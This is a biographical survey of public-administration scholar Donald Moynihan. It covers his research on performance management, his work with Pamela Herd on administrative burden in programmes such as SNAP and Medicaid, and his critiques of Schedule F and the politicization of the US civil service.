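# Donald Moynihan: the career and ideas of a public-administration scholar

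## From Syracuse to Wisconsin: research on performance management

Donald Moynihan is an Irish-American scholar of public administration who has taught at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy since 2024. He became known for research on whether officials use the performance data that governments collect. He later studied, with the sociologist Pamela Herd, the effort people must spend to get help from public programmes. Since 2025 he has been a prominent critic of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The Ford School's *Don Moynihan* profile lists citations of his work in the budget proposals of Presidents Obama and Biden, and presentations to the World Bank, the OECD and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget. His newsletter, *Can We Still Govern?*,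 gets more than two million page views a year, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*.

Public administration is the study of how governments organise, staff and run their agencies. Once a legislature has voted for a benefit or a border force, somebody has to hire people, divide up the money, write the forms and find out whether it works. A recurring difficulty is that managers in a public agency have no profit figure by which to judge how they are doing. The agency also answers to several authorities, who may have written their disagreements into its goals. Moynihan (2025) points out in *The Civil Service as a Problem-Solving Institution* that accounting to all of them takes up resources that a private firm would more likely spend on its mission.

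Moynihan studied public administration at the University of Limerick, where he took a BA, and then at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, where he took a master's degree in 1998 and a doctorate in 2002. His thesis dealt with performance management, then commonly called "managing for results", in US state governments. After a year as a visiting assistant professor at Michigan State University, he joined the Bush School at Texas A&M in 2003. In 2005 he moved to the La Follette School of Public Affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he stayed for thirteen years and directed the school from 2016 to 2018.

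At Wisconsin he wrote about the response to Hurricane Katrina, local election officials and what motivates public employees. He also published his first papers with Herd and some early work on how presidents treat the civil service, but he kept returning to performance management. The National Academy of Public Administration elected him a fellow in 2011, and in 2014 he received the Kershaw Award, which goes every two years to a scholar under 40 for contributions to policy analysis and management.

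### Why measurement spread and use did not

Performance management means setting goals for agencies, measuring results and expecting managers to use the figures in decisions. Washington had tried versions of it before, such as zero-based budgeting, but each new president dropped what the last one had launched. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) had the advantage of being a statute. *Government Performance and Results Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, lists the law's main requirements: strategic plans with overall goals, annual plans with quantifiable measures, and reports on how far the agency met them. Many states were passing similar laws.

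In *The Dynamics of Performance Management*, Moynihan (2008) set out to explain why governments had built so many measurement systems and got so little from them. His explanation starts with the states, which required plans and measures but largely kept their old controls on managers. Reformers had designed performance management as a bargain in which managers would accept clear goals and public reporting, and politicians and central offices would loosen the rules on how those managers hired, paid and spent. Each half of the bargain depends on the other. A prison warden may learn from the figures that a drug-treatment scheme is failing, but she can do little about it if she cannot move the money or reassign the staff.

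Moynihan traced this to the incentives of elected officials. A law that requires strategic plans and annual reports is easy to pass, and it lets a governor tell voters that government is now accountable for its results. Giving managers more freedom is harder, because it takes power away from legislators and central offices and exposes politicians to blame when a manager uses the freedom badly. Measurement therefore spread because of its symbolic appeal. The disappointing record of the state reforms does not quite refute the theory behind them, since hardly anyone had tried all of it.

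Freedom for managers would still not have been enough, because performance data are ambiguous. In prisons, which Moynihan had studied in three states, a drop in reoffending may be due to better work by the prisons, a stronger local economy, or fewer arrests by the police. The reoffending rate also covers only part of what a prison is for, and people still have to decide how much weight to give rehabilitation against security or cost. An agency head defending a budget and an examiner looking for savings will pick different figures and interpret the same figure differently.

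Moynihan proposed what he called an interactive dialogue model of performance information use, in which numbers have no inherent meaning and people interpret them by talking to one another. Producing data therefore does not guarantee its use, which depends on who is in the conversation and what the conversation is for. Staff who meet to find out why a programme is struggling can combine a measure with what they know of the work. In a budget hearing, participants are more likely to use the same measure to argue for their side.

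He had already tested the idea on the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), the Bush administration's scheme for grading federal programmes. OMB examiners scored each programme on its purpose and design, planning, management and results, and rated it on a scale from ineffective to effective. The administration tied the scores to the president's budget proposal, which seems to imply that a given score points to a given budget. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Performance*, Moynihan (2006) asked graduate students to assess PART evaluations. Students who looked at the same programme reasoned logically but reached different conclusions about how well it was doing and how much money it should get.

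Readers move from a programme's rating to a budget decision by applying an unstated rule, called a "warrant" in argumentation theory, so the same poor rating can support different decisions. Someone who believes money should go where it produces results will read "ineffective" as a reason to cut. Someone who thinks the programme is failing because it has too few staff will read it as a reason to spend more, and a third reader may leave the budget alone and replace the management. Gilmour (2006) raised the same puzzle with the example of the Border Patrol, since few people apart from some libertarians would treat its failures as a reason to cut it.

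The experiment was exploratory, as Moynihan said. The students had no agency to defend and no instructions from the White House, so the exercise shows that reasonable people can disagree over one set of ratings, but not how often budget examiners do. Moynihan expected performance information to influence decisions, though not always in the same way, so ratings could still be worth collecting even if the same one can justify a cut, an increase or neither. He was attacking the official theory of performance budgeting, which had promised a more mechanical effect.

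The 2008 book won the best-book award of the Academy of Management's Public and Nonprofit Division and, in 2012, the American Political Science Association's Herbert Simon book award.

### Testing the federal reforms

The dialogue model implies that laws requiring agencies to produce data should do little to change how managers behave, while laws requiring managers to discuss the data should do more. Federal reform provided a rough test of this, because Congress and two presidents tried different routines over two decades, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, repeatedly surveyed federal managers about them.

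The first set of results came from *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?* (Moynihan and Lavertu, 2012), written with Stéphane Lavertu of Ohio State University and based on the GAO surveys of 2000 and 2007. In 2000, 53 per cent of managers said they had taken part in GPRA work such as developing measures or checking progress on goals. In 2007, just over 31 per cent said they had taken part in work on PART, under which OMB carried out 1,015 evaluations in five years. If the reforms worked as promised, the managers who took part should have used performance data more than those who did not.

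The surveys asked managers to rate, from "no extent" to "a very great extent", how much they used performance information for a list of tasks. Moynihan and Lavertu sorted the tasks into two groups. Purposeful use meant changing work processes, setting priorities, allocating resources, setting expectations for staff or rewarding them. Passive use meant refining the measures and revising the goals, which keeps the performance system running but may change nothing else. Their models controlled for the manager's agency, seniority and discretion, the difficulty of measuring the work, and several other factors that might affect the answers.

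| Use of performance data | Managers involved in GPRA | Managers involved in PART |
|---|---|---|
| Refining measures and goals (passive) | More use | More use; 12.5 percentage points for refining measures |
| Changing work processes | More use | More use |
| Setting priorities | More use | No significant difference |
| Allocating resources, managing and rewarding staff | Little or no effect | Little or no effect; 3 points lower for rewards |

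The percentage points refer to the share of managers who said they used the data to a great or very great extent. Involvement made managers more likely to use performance measures to develop better measures, which is a rather bleak result given the ambitions of the two reforms.

Moynihan and Lavertu offered two reasons. The first is that both reforms concentrated on creating goals and data, so people did that. The second is that passive use is the only kind outsiders can easily check. A congressional committee can see whether a plan includes the goal it asked for, and OMB can see whether an agency adopted its recommended measure, but neither can watch a manager decide how to divide next month's work. Managers therefore have to do at least what overseers can observe.

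Managers did report more use where they saw their leaders as committed to results, where they regularly discussed performance with colleagues and supervisors, and where they could tell what action a measure called for. These findings fit the dialogue model but deserve some caution, because the same people described both their surroundings and their own behaviour in a single questionnaire, and enthusiasts may have rated everything highly. The weak results for the two reforms are harder to attribute to bias, because managers who volunteer for performance work probably already like data, which should have made the reforms look better than they were.

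In the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, Congress kept the plans and reports and added routines for using them. Agencies now had to pick a small number of priority goals, name an official responsible for each and review progress every quarter. OMB also had to set goals that cut across agencies. Moynihan and Kroll (2016) used later GAO surveys to examine the new routines in *Performance Management Routines That Work?*. Managers with experience of the cross-agency goals, priority goals or data-driven reviews were more likely to report using performance data in decisions, and those who thought their reviews were well run reported even more use.

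The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) described the design in more detail. Moynihan and Alexander Kroll, of Florida International University, compared surveys from 2007 and 2012–13 on four kinds of use: performance measurement, programme management, problem solving and managing employees. All three routines went together with purposeful use, and the 2007 survey, taken before the Act, showed nothing similar. That comparison matters because the worry about enthusiasts applies more strongly to this study than to the earlier one. If data-minded managers simply say yes to everything, they should have done so in 2007 too. An early version of the paper, *A Performance Management Reform That Works?*, also describes agency fixed effects, which compare managers within the same agency and so account for some agencies being better run. This method cannot rule out that the keenest managers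 within each agency ended up in the reviews.

Five years later, the two used four waves of surveys, from 2000 to 2016–17, to study the larger question of who should lead reform. The political scientist Terry Moe had argued in 1989 that presidents care about an effective bureaucracy because they answer to the whole public, while legislators do not because they answer to narrower interests. In *Tools of Control?*, Kroll and Moynihan (2021) found that the reform Congress led in 2010 was associated with more purposeful use of performance data overall, while responses to PART, the president's reform, followed partisan lines. They argue that civil servants are quicker to see a president's scheme as a political instrument, and that a bipartisan statute arouses less suspicion and lasts long enough for someone to fix its flaws.

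The government's own auditors were less positive. GAO reported in 2018 that managers' use of data for decisions had changed little over 20 years and in general had not improved since its 2013 survey. The two findings can both be right, because GAO was describing the average manager, while Moynihan and Kroll compared managers who had been through the new routines with managers who had not. GAO also found more use where agencies held data-driven reviews. The routines may have increased data use among the managers who took part but reached too few of them to raise the average. But the average would also stay flat if the reviews mainly involved managers who already liked data, and the surveys cannot fully separate the two explanations. The cross-agency goals also have a mixed record. In *Insights from Subject-Matter Specialists on Addressing Crosscutting Performance Challenges* (June 2026), GAO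 repeated its decades-old complaint that federal agencies do not coordinate well enough on shared work.

### From using data to better results

All of these studies measure what managers say they do with data. Taxpayers presumably care more about whether programmes get better, and a manager can study figures every quarter without improving anything. Moynihan has said he settled for the indirect measure because he thinks it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess how a government-wide mandate affects actual performance. Every agency comes under the law at the same time, leaving no comparison group, and no common measure covers both food inspection and foreign aid.

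Whether using performance data improves results is easier to study in schools, because many schools do much the same job and their outcomes are recorded. Han and Moynihan (2022), in *Does Managerial Use of Performance Information Matter to Organizational Outcomes?*, matched Texas school principals' reports of their own data use to objective results for their schools. Good schools may attract principals who like data, so the study controlled for each school's past performance relative to others. It also used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to principals whose level of data use was unusual for someone in their circumstances, so that heavy and light users resemble each other on measured traits. After these adjustments, the use of performance information was still linked to school outcomes, and the link depended on what principals used the information for.

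This partly answers the objection, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a principal's energy, and a Texas school has clearer outcomes than most federal programmes. Any gains are also unlikely to be large. Presenting an early version of the work, Moynihan and Han (2019) cited a research overview that found a small positive effect of performance management on performance, along with considerable evidence that such systems can produce perverse outcomes.

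By then Moynihan was also studying how people make sense of government metrics, the subject of *Behavioral Public Performance* (2020), which he wrote with Oliver James, Asmus Olsen and Gregg Van Ryzin. One of the book's themes is negativity bias, the tendency of bad results to hold people's attention more than good ones. A government may hope to reward excellence by publishing its performance data, but readers focus on the failures, and civil servants learn that they gain more by avoiding embarrassment than by doing outstanding work. Moynihan thinks agencies could use the bias to look for their own worst performers and send help there first. But what embarrasses an agency may have little to do with its performance. In 2012 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, made the front pages for holding a staff retreat in Las Vegas, and the government responded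 by restricting travel for years, which cut into employee training.

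## Administrative burden: the work with Pamela Herd

Moynihan's performance research studied government from its managers' point of view. In 2010 he and his wife, Pamela Herd, a sociologist at Wisconsin, began publishing together on the people those managers serve. The subject was partly personal. Selker (2026), in *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, recounts that Moynihan could not work out his own immigration forms when he came from Ireland, despite having a doctorate in public administration. The couple later found it overwhelming to deal with the agencies that could help their disabled child.

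Their first paper on the subject, *Red Tape and Democracy* (2010), examined how rules affect citizens' rights. Scholars had often studied red tape, but mostly by asking public managers how much it got in their way. In June 2010 Moynihan brought about two dozen researchers to Madison and argued for more attention to people trying to use a programme. UW–Madison reported at the time that his work with Herd suggested red tape burdens some groups more than others and can force them to trade away some of their rights.

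In a 2012 study of election officials who had to carry out new voting rules, Moynihan and three political scientists, Barry Burden, David Canon and Kenneth Mayer, defined administrative burden as "an individual's experience of policy implementation as onerous". Moynihan and Herd then applied the definition to the public. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey 2014), which reached print in 2015, divided the experience into learning, psychological and compliance costs, and researchers still use that division.

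In an article that the Ford School republished, Selker gives Moynihan and Herd a little too much credit by saying that they coined the term "administrative burden". Governments had long worried about the burdens of regulation on businesses, and Herd and Moynihan (2018) acknowledge in *Administrative Burden*, the book that established their reputation on the subject, that the phrase may bring business regulation to mind. American law also defines "burden", as the time, effort and money that people spend on giving information to a federal agency. That definition leaves out people who never hear of a benefit, because they spend no time on its forms, and it counts an hour of humiliation the same as any other hour. Moynihan and Herd's contribution was to put these experiences into one framework and ask who had caused them.

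### The three costs

Learning costs are the time and effort it takes to find out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and what it requires. Compliance costs come from meeting the requirements, for example by filling in forms, collecting documents and travelling to an office. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of autonomy from having to answer to officials.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food assistance formerly known as food stamps, involves all three. Suppose a supermarket cashier loses half her hours. She may assume that SNAP is only for people without jobs, and if nobody corrects her, she will never apply. If she finds out she might qualify, she still has to learn how the programme counts her income and which documents will prove it.

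Next she fills in the application, finds her payslips and arranges an interview. States must interview each household when it applies and again when it renews, typically at least once a year, according to CBPP's *Improving SNAP And Medicaid Access*. If the caseworker rings while she is at the till, she may miss the call, and the agency can then reject her without deciding whether she was eligible. She has described her finances to a stranger and does not know whether help will arrive before the rent is due. She may also dread paying with a benefit card in front of her colleagues.

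According to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, the average SNAP participant receives roughly $2,500 a year. Small obstacles put off many eligible people, even though anyone weighing only time against money would do a lot of paperwork for that amount. Moynihan and Herd explained this using behavioural research, which finds that confusion and hassle deter people more than classical economic models predict.

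### What the book claimed

The 2018 book, subtitled *Policymaking by Other Means*, argues that burdens have large effects, that they fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, and that governments can choose to change them. The evidence for the first claim is the strongest, because some of it comes from experiments. In one that Herd and Moynihan cite, helping families complete the federal student aid form raised college enrolment by 29 per cent. Newer trials also support the claim. In *Helping low-income families access WIC and free early childhood education*, Valant and Weixler (2026) gave randomly chosen SNAP applicants information about other programmes or help in applying. Both greatly increased applications to WIC, which provides food for mothers and young children.

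Herd and Moynihan support the claim about inequality by comparing take-up, the share of eligible people who actually receive a benefit. Take-up is close to 100 per cent for Social Security and Medicare, which serve nearly all older Americans, but only about 65 per cent for SNAP and 50 to 70 per cent for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmes for the poor have to check who is poor, which creates work for applicants. The comparison is suggestive, although programmes also differ in what they offer and some people may not want the benefit. Cash welfare allows a closer comparison over time. Its take-up was 77 to 86 per cent before the welfare reform of the 1990s, while the programme that replaced it reaches 42 to 52 per cent of eligible people.

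Herd and Moynihan have since complicated this part of the argument. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (2023) found that the average burden in American social programmes had fallen over 30 years, but the gap between people who face heavy burdens and those who face light ones had grown. Burdens fell for many people because Medicaid expanded and more help came through the tax system. But states run their programmes differently and tax rules are complex, so a poor family's burden depends a good deal on where it lives and what kind of help it needs.

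The book's most contentious claim is that many burdens are deliberate. Its starkest example is the treatment of German Jews who tried to reach the United States in the 1930s. American law allowed about 26,000 German immigrants a year, but two-thirds of the places went unused between 1932 and 1938. Applicants had to produce police and military records from the government they were fleeing, along with proof that they would not need public support. As early as 1930 the State Department had told its consuls in Germany to issue visas for no more than a tenth of the quota, a restriction that required no new law from Congress.

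Few cases come with written instructions like these, so Herd and Moynihan usually infer intent from the weakness of the official reason. If a state requires voters to show identification to stop a fraud for which there is little evidence, they think it fair to conclude that the state aims to limit voting. That may often be right, but a legislator can also sincerely believe that such fraud is common. The book also treats failing to remove a burden as a choice, which makes its claim about intent hard to disprove.

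Incompetence and inattention explain some burdens better than deliberate choice does. The Obama administration badly wanted people to buy health insurance on its new federal exchange, but the launch was a disaster. In *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, published in Moynihan's newsletter, a former OMB official lists "benign neglect", the build-up of small decisions whose effects nobody notices, among the usual explanations. Decisions about burdens also don't always follow party lines. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, says George W. Bush's administration removed barriers to SNAP.

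The book won four awards. It received the National Academy of Public Administration's Louis Brownlow award in 2019 and prizes from sections of the American Society for Public Administration and the Academy of Management in 2020. In 2022 it won the American Political Science Association's Herbert Simon book award, which Moynihan had won once before.

### Moving the work to the state

If burdens are a matter of choice, an agency can reduce them in two ways. It can ask for less, for instance by accepting an applicant's word that she is a citizen. Or it can do the work itself, for instance by checking her citizenship in a government database, which keeps the safeguard but saves her from having to find her birth certificate.

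In 2013, Herd, Moynihan, Thomas DeLeire and Hope Harvey used a mix of methods to study the second approach in Wisconsin's Medicaid programme. The state had changed its procedures so that applicants had less to do, and had even enrolled some people automatically. The researchers concluded that these changes had raised take-up. They argued that a state could reach more eligible people this way without weakening its checks on who qualified, a timely point because many states were about to expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. A case study of one state cannot cleanly separate the effect of easier procedures from that of other changes at the time. Automatic enrolment also does less for people who already have other insurance or who would have to pay premiums.

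Evidence from Massachusetts suggests that automatic enrolment can still have a large effect. When the state suspended it for health insurance, new enrolments fell by 33 per cent, according to *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, a piece in Moynihan's newsletter. Information and personal assistance have much smaller effects.

In 2018 Moynihan moved to Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy as the first holder of its McCourt Chair, and Herd joined the same school. In 2021 he became a founding co-director of the Better Government Lab, which looks for technology and other ways to help governments improve access to benefits. His grants for such work include $2.35 million from the Gates Foundation for 2024 to 2027. He has also studied Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, and evaluated automated Medicaid renewals with Herd and others.

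The lab also studied the SNAP interview. *Administrative checkpoints, burdens, and human-centered design* (Kim, Herd and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "administrative checkpoint", a step that applicants must complete before their case can proceed. The researchers tested text-message reminders and more flexible scheduling in a field experiment in Boulder County, Colorado. The Digital Government Hub, an online library that hosts the working paper, reports significant increases in both completed interviews and approvals. The eligibility rules did not change, so the extra approvals went to people who already qualified. Two of the five authors worked for Code for America, a civic technology group that has also funded Moynihan's research.

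A larger experiment gives a better estimate of the effect. In *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, a working paper on 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles, some applicants could start the interview themselves instead of waiting for a caseworker's call. Access to this option raised approvals by six percentage points and doubled the number of early approvals. Long-term participation rose by only a little over two points, perhaps because some people who missed out at first reapplied and because households must interview again to renew. Offices with low approval rates improved the most, while those with high rates changed little or not at all.

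In *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, Moynihan notes that the interview requirement comes from Agriculture Department regulations, so the department could relax it without waiting for Congress. Officials may not want to, though. In 2021 Moynihan, Martin Baekgaard and Mette Kjærgaard Thomsen published a study of "burden tolerance", their term for the willingness to let other people face burdens. Their survey of local politicians in Denmark included an experiment that varied how deserving a welfare claimant seemed. Right-wing politicians tolerated more burden, and politicians who had received benefits themselves tolerated less. Politicians in general were less willing to impose burdens on a claimant who seemed deserving.

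Americans make similar distinctions. In an experiment on food aid after a disaster, Jill Nicholson-Crotty and two colleagues found that people supported a programme less when it imposed burdens on military veterans. Support also fell when the programme was easy for parolees to use, although neither group is to blame for a hurricane.

### The case for burdens

Governments need to know which applicants are eligible, and the public wants some protection against fraud. Herd and Moynihan accept these reasons for checking applicants and treat the right amount of checking as a trade-off. They suggest that stopping one fraudulent claim might justify losing one eligible person, but that losing ten or a hundred would be too many. They want agencies to estimate how many fraudulent claims a new requirement would stop and how many eligible people it would lose before adding it, and to prefer fewer burdens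 when the evidence is unclear.

Economists have a bolder defence, that the hassle itself can be useful. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a tedious application process, or "ordeal", could direct limited aid to the people who need it most, because others would not bother. Lecture notes from MIT give an example in which a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to the intended recipient and 10 to an impostor. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 10 units, the impostor has nothing to gain, while the intended recipient still gains 90.

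The example works because the process burdens both people equally. If the intended recipient is seriously ill or reads poorly, the forms may impose a burden of 110 units on her but only 5 on an impostor who is good at paperwork. The ordeal then screens her out, and the impostor collects the money. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, describe this as a Catch-22, since the people who most need help are often the least able to apply for it.

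Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from economists. Moynihan's *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* cites research by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li on the Social Security Administration's closure of local offices. The closures reduced access more for people with severe disabilities and little education than for others, which is the opposite of good targeting. There was also no sign in the Los Angeles experiment that flexible interviews let in people with less need, and applicants poor enough to qualify for emergency benefits gained the most.

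Health insurance complicates the argument for both sides. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a 2025 study by Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner, people who joined a plan only through automatic enrolment tended to be younger and healthier, and many came from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Paperwork would have kept out people with less need of care, which seems to support ordeals, but an insurance pool needs healthy members to balance the cost of sick ones and may gain from enrolling them. Whether an ordeal targets aid well therefore depends on the programme and on what makes the process hard. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) similarly recommends weighing costs against benefits case by case, because he finds the usual defences of paperwork, including privacy and the prevention of reckless choices, more attractive in principle than in practice.

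### A crowded vocabulary

Critics can also ask whether the field needed another word for bureaucratic hassle. Researchers already had "red tape", economists had "ordeals", and Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, used "sludge" for frictions that may be frustrating, stigmatising or humiliating, which is very close to the idea of psychological costs. Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan (2020) tried to prevent confusion with *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, a guide published in a journal in 2022. They compared the four concepts, including whether each refers to something objective and whether it assumes that somebody created the friction deliberately.

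| Term | What it refers to | Bad by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordeal mechanism | A cost that deters people who want a benefit less | No |
| Red tape | Rules that take effort to follow and serve no legitimate purpose | Yes |
| Sludge | Excessive or unjustified friction, in companies as well as government | Yes |
| Administrative burden | A person's experience of a public programme as onerous | No |

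The distinction matters most for rules that have a good purpose. A fraud check that works is not red tape, but it can still be a burden for the person who has to pass it. One drawback of defining burden by experience is that an agency cannot identify it by reading its own rules. The same form may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, so researchers have to ask people. Moynihan has helped develop a short survey measure for this purpose, and Roll, Despard and Chun (2025), in *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid*, asked a nationally representative sample of low-wage workers about burden. Sludge is also hard to measure. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, calls existing definitions of it vague and hard to apply.

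Moynihan defends the concept largely on practical grounds. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, present it to economists as an "intuitive and accessible" way for researchers and policymakers to improve public services. A shared term lets a sociologist who has interviewed mothers about food aid compare findings with an economist who has enrolment data, and it gives officials a name for a problem they might otherwise see only as separate forms. The underlying idea is not wholly new, and the 2025 article does not depend on its novelty.

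### Into federal policy

*Reducing Administrative Burdens* (Moynihan and Hybschmann 2025) traces how the Biden administration took up the vocabulary of administrative burden, beginning with an executive order in which Biden, on his first day in office, told agencies to look for barriers in their programmes. In July 2021 an OMB report stated that administrative burden "exacerbates inequality". In a second executive order that December, Biden told agencies to cut paperwork and reduce the "time taxes" they imposed on the public.

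The framework's influence is clearest in the paperwork guidance that OMB issued in April 2022. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an office within OMB reviews federal forms and the hours people need to complete them. Agencies had generally read their duties under the act narrowly. The new guidance named learning, compliance and psychological costs and encouraged agencies to measure and reduce all three. The same year, OMB rewrote its budget instructions, known as Circular A-11, to make the public's experience of services a central theme of agency planning. It used the planning and reporting system of the GPRA Modernization Act, the performance law that Moynihan had spent years studying.

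The results are harder to judge. The Department of Homeland Security reported cutting 21 million hours of paperwork, and a 2024 government report described 49 projects at 18 agencies. But the hours saved do not measure how many more eligible people received help, and by one estimate Americans leave more than $140 billion in benefits unclaimed each year. Moynihan and Hybschmann see substantial progress, though Moynihan was assessing a policy built partly on his own ideas. They also stress that most agencies lack specialists who know how to redesign a service around its users.

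In 2022 Moynihan received the Midwest Political Science Association's Herbert Simon Award for a mid-career scholar, which is separate from the book prize of the same name. He was president of the Public Management Research Association from 2015 to 2017 and led the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management in 2023–24. He and Herd moved to Michigan in 2024. According to the Ford School's *Administrative burdens* page, they won the Riccucci-O'Leary Award in 2026 for the best article on diversity in public management.

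In December 2024 Congress passed the Government Service Delivery Improvement Act with support from both parties. The law requires every agency to name a senior official responsible for service delivery and OMB to appoint a government-wide lead, who must consider factors such as ease of use, fairness, burden and waiting times. The statute gave the effort a more durable basis than executive orders, which a new president can revoke. But Moynihan and Hybschmann warned that its terms were broad enough for a new administration to redirect the work. The Trump administration has shown less interest in reducing burdens.

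## The civil service, state capacity and DOGE

Moynihan criticised presidents for putting loyalty ahead of competence long before Donald Trump ran for office. He wrote *The Triumph of Loyalty Over Competence* (2010) with Alasdair Roberts, then at Suffolk University, about how George W. Bush ran the government. They thought Bush's official management agenda, which included the PART ratings, mattered less than his attempt to tighten political control over federal agencies. Such efforts had revived under Reagan, and Bush took them to an extreme.

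Moynihan and Roberts objected largely on practical grounds. Bush's administration chose people for their loyalty and let political goals crowd out rational decisions, and the two argued that this had undermined Bush's own policies. Staff chosen for loyalty share the president's aims but may not know how to achieve them.

### Schedule F

In October 2020 Trump issued an executive order creating Schedule F, which told agencies to reclassify career officials in policy roles so that political appointees could dismiss them without the usual protections. Trump left office before anyone carried it out, but Moynihan (2021), in *Public Management for Populists*, warned that the idea could return. He considered it the most significant change proposed to the federal civil service since its creation, and objected that conservative think tanks and legal theorists had inspired it and that the administration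 had prepared it in relative secrecy, without going to Congress.

Nobody knew exactly how many people the order would affect. Moynihan thought it could be tens or even hundreds of thousands. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, cites an estimate of 2 to 4 per cent of the civilian workforce of about two million, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 people. Even the lower figure is about ten times the number of posts a new president normally fills.

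Trump's order rested on the arguments that the president is responsible for the executive branch and so may remove people in it, and that government performs badly because it is so hard to fire anyone. In *What you need to know about Schedule F*, a newsletter post that collects his writing on the subject, Moynihan replies that the order leaves the president as the only judge of good performance. American civil servants normally work under rules written by Congress and also answer to Congress. Without those rules, an official could be fired for disappointing the president even if she did her job correctly.

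Moynihan's example is the aid to Ukraine that Trump withheld during his first term. Career officials at OMB and the Defense Department warned that holding back money Congress had approved was illegal, and an intelligence official raised the matter through whistleblower channels. Trump's first impeachment followed. A Defense Department finance official who had raised concerns later lost her nomination to a senior post. Under Schedule F, the administration could have fired people like her much more easily.

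Moynihan also argues that politicization makes agencies perform worse. Russell Vought, who ran OMB at the time, planned to reclassify 88 per cent of its career staff, and in the administration's last year the agency's employee engagement score fell from 76 to 55 per cent. The pandemic began that year, so the plan may explain only part of the fall. Better evidence comes from the political scientist David Lewis, who found that programmes run by political appointees got lower PART scores than those run by career managers. The examiners who gave those scores worked for the White House, so they had little reason to be hard on its appointees.

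By 2022 he was at least as worried about democracy as about competence. In *Delegitimization, Deconstruction and Control* (2022), he argued that Trump had contributed to democratic backsliding by treating public officials as enemies of the people, weakening agencies' capacity and making loyalty to the leader a primary virtue. A politicized government could become worse at serving the public and more dangerous to its opponents at the same time, because it takes much less skill to frighten an official or cancel a grant than to run a health insurance exchange. This helps reconcile the paper with the argument about Bush, which might otherwise suggest that incompetent loyalists would be bad at authoritarian rule as well.

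Moynihan increasingly made this case to general readers, in opinion articles and in posts on *Can We Still Govern?*. He had recently moved to Michigan as the J. Ira and Nicki Harris Family Professor of Public Policy when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revived Schedule F on his first day back in office, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The government's personnel office published a proposed rule for it that April, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

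### Two threats to state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. In *Rescuing state capacity*, Moynihan (2025) complained that public policy scholars usually take it for granted, and named two threats to it. Proceduralism, the accumulation of rules and reviews, does its damage slowly, while politicization is the more immediate danger. He thinks Trump has created a new model of politicization that combines a presidency built around personal loyalty with threats against individual public servants and job protections weak enough to allow purges.

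He explained proceduralism more fully that December in *The Civil Service as a Problem-Solving Institution*. Officials have to answer freedom-of-information requests, invite public comment and follow anti-corruption rules when they buy things or award grants. Each requirement is easy to defend, but together they slow decisions and encourage caution. Agencies also add requirements of their own. A nervous lawyer writes an internal rule that goes beyond the statute, and after following it for years, staff believe Congress required it. Moynihan calls this "folk proceduralism", and a bolder general counsel can sometimes undo it without a new law.

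Some on the left distrust this argument. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* argues that those who blame procedure rely on anecdotes, above all California's failure to build high-speed rail, and repeat the case for deregulating business. Moynihan's account also gives few measurements of how much delay the rules cause. But he does not propose abolishing the rules, and his examples of overcautious lawyers would apply even to an agency whose formal rules were all sensible.

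Moynihan shares part of the Trump administration's diagnosis. He agrees that the government hires slowly and that Congress should address valid complaints about inflexible hiring and firing. Federal screening often rewards applicants who simply declare themselves excellent, so he favours having experts in the field review applications and test people's skills. That changes how an agency picks its staff but keeps politicians out of the choice. Schedule F replaces the merit standard altogether with the president's preferences. On this account, a reform differs from a purge in who judges merit and by what rules, and a reform could still lead to many people losing their jobs.

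At a Harvard event that Selker describes, Moynihan said he feared that problems which "genuinely need to be solved" would get mixed up with a broader attack on bureaucracy. Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, a book about government technology, agreed that the administration was breaking norms, but she wanted to dismantle more of the administrative state before anyone rushed to rebuild it. Many civil servants had told her they would welcome somebody taking a sledgehammer to the rules that held them back, and DOGE had not done that.

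### Why expertise needs protection

Moynihan defends job security for civil servants as an incentive to develop expertise, an argument that holds whether or not they deserve it. He takes it from the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, whose premise is that much of what officials learn is of little use elsewhere. Few private employers would pay for five years' experience of the rules on benefits for veterans' families. An official will make the effort to master those rules only if she expects to keep her job long enough to use the knowledge and her superiors will listen to what she has learned. Politicians who want a competent government therefore have reason to offer both security and some influence. Civil service laws make that offer credible because they stop politicians from withdrawing it at will.

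If either part of the bargain disappears, officials lose their reason to learn. Moynihan cites Mark Richardson's study of the first Trump administration, which found that employees who saw their workplace becoming more political were less likely to invest in expertise and more likely to think about leaving. The bargain also fails when a president values loyalty above competence, because he no longer wants the officials' expertise.

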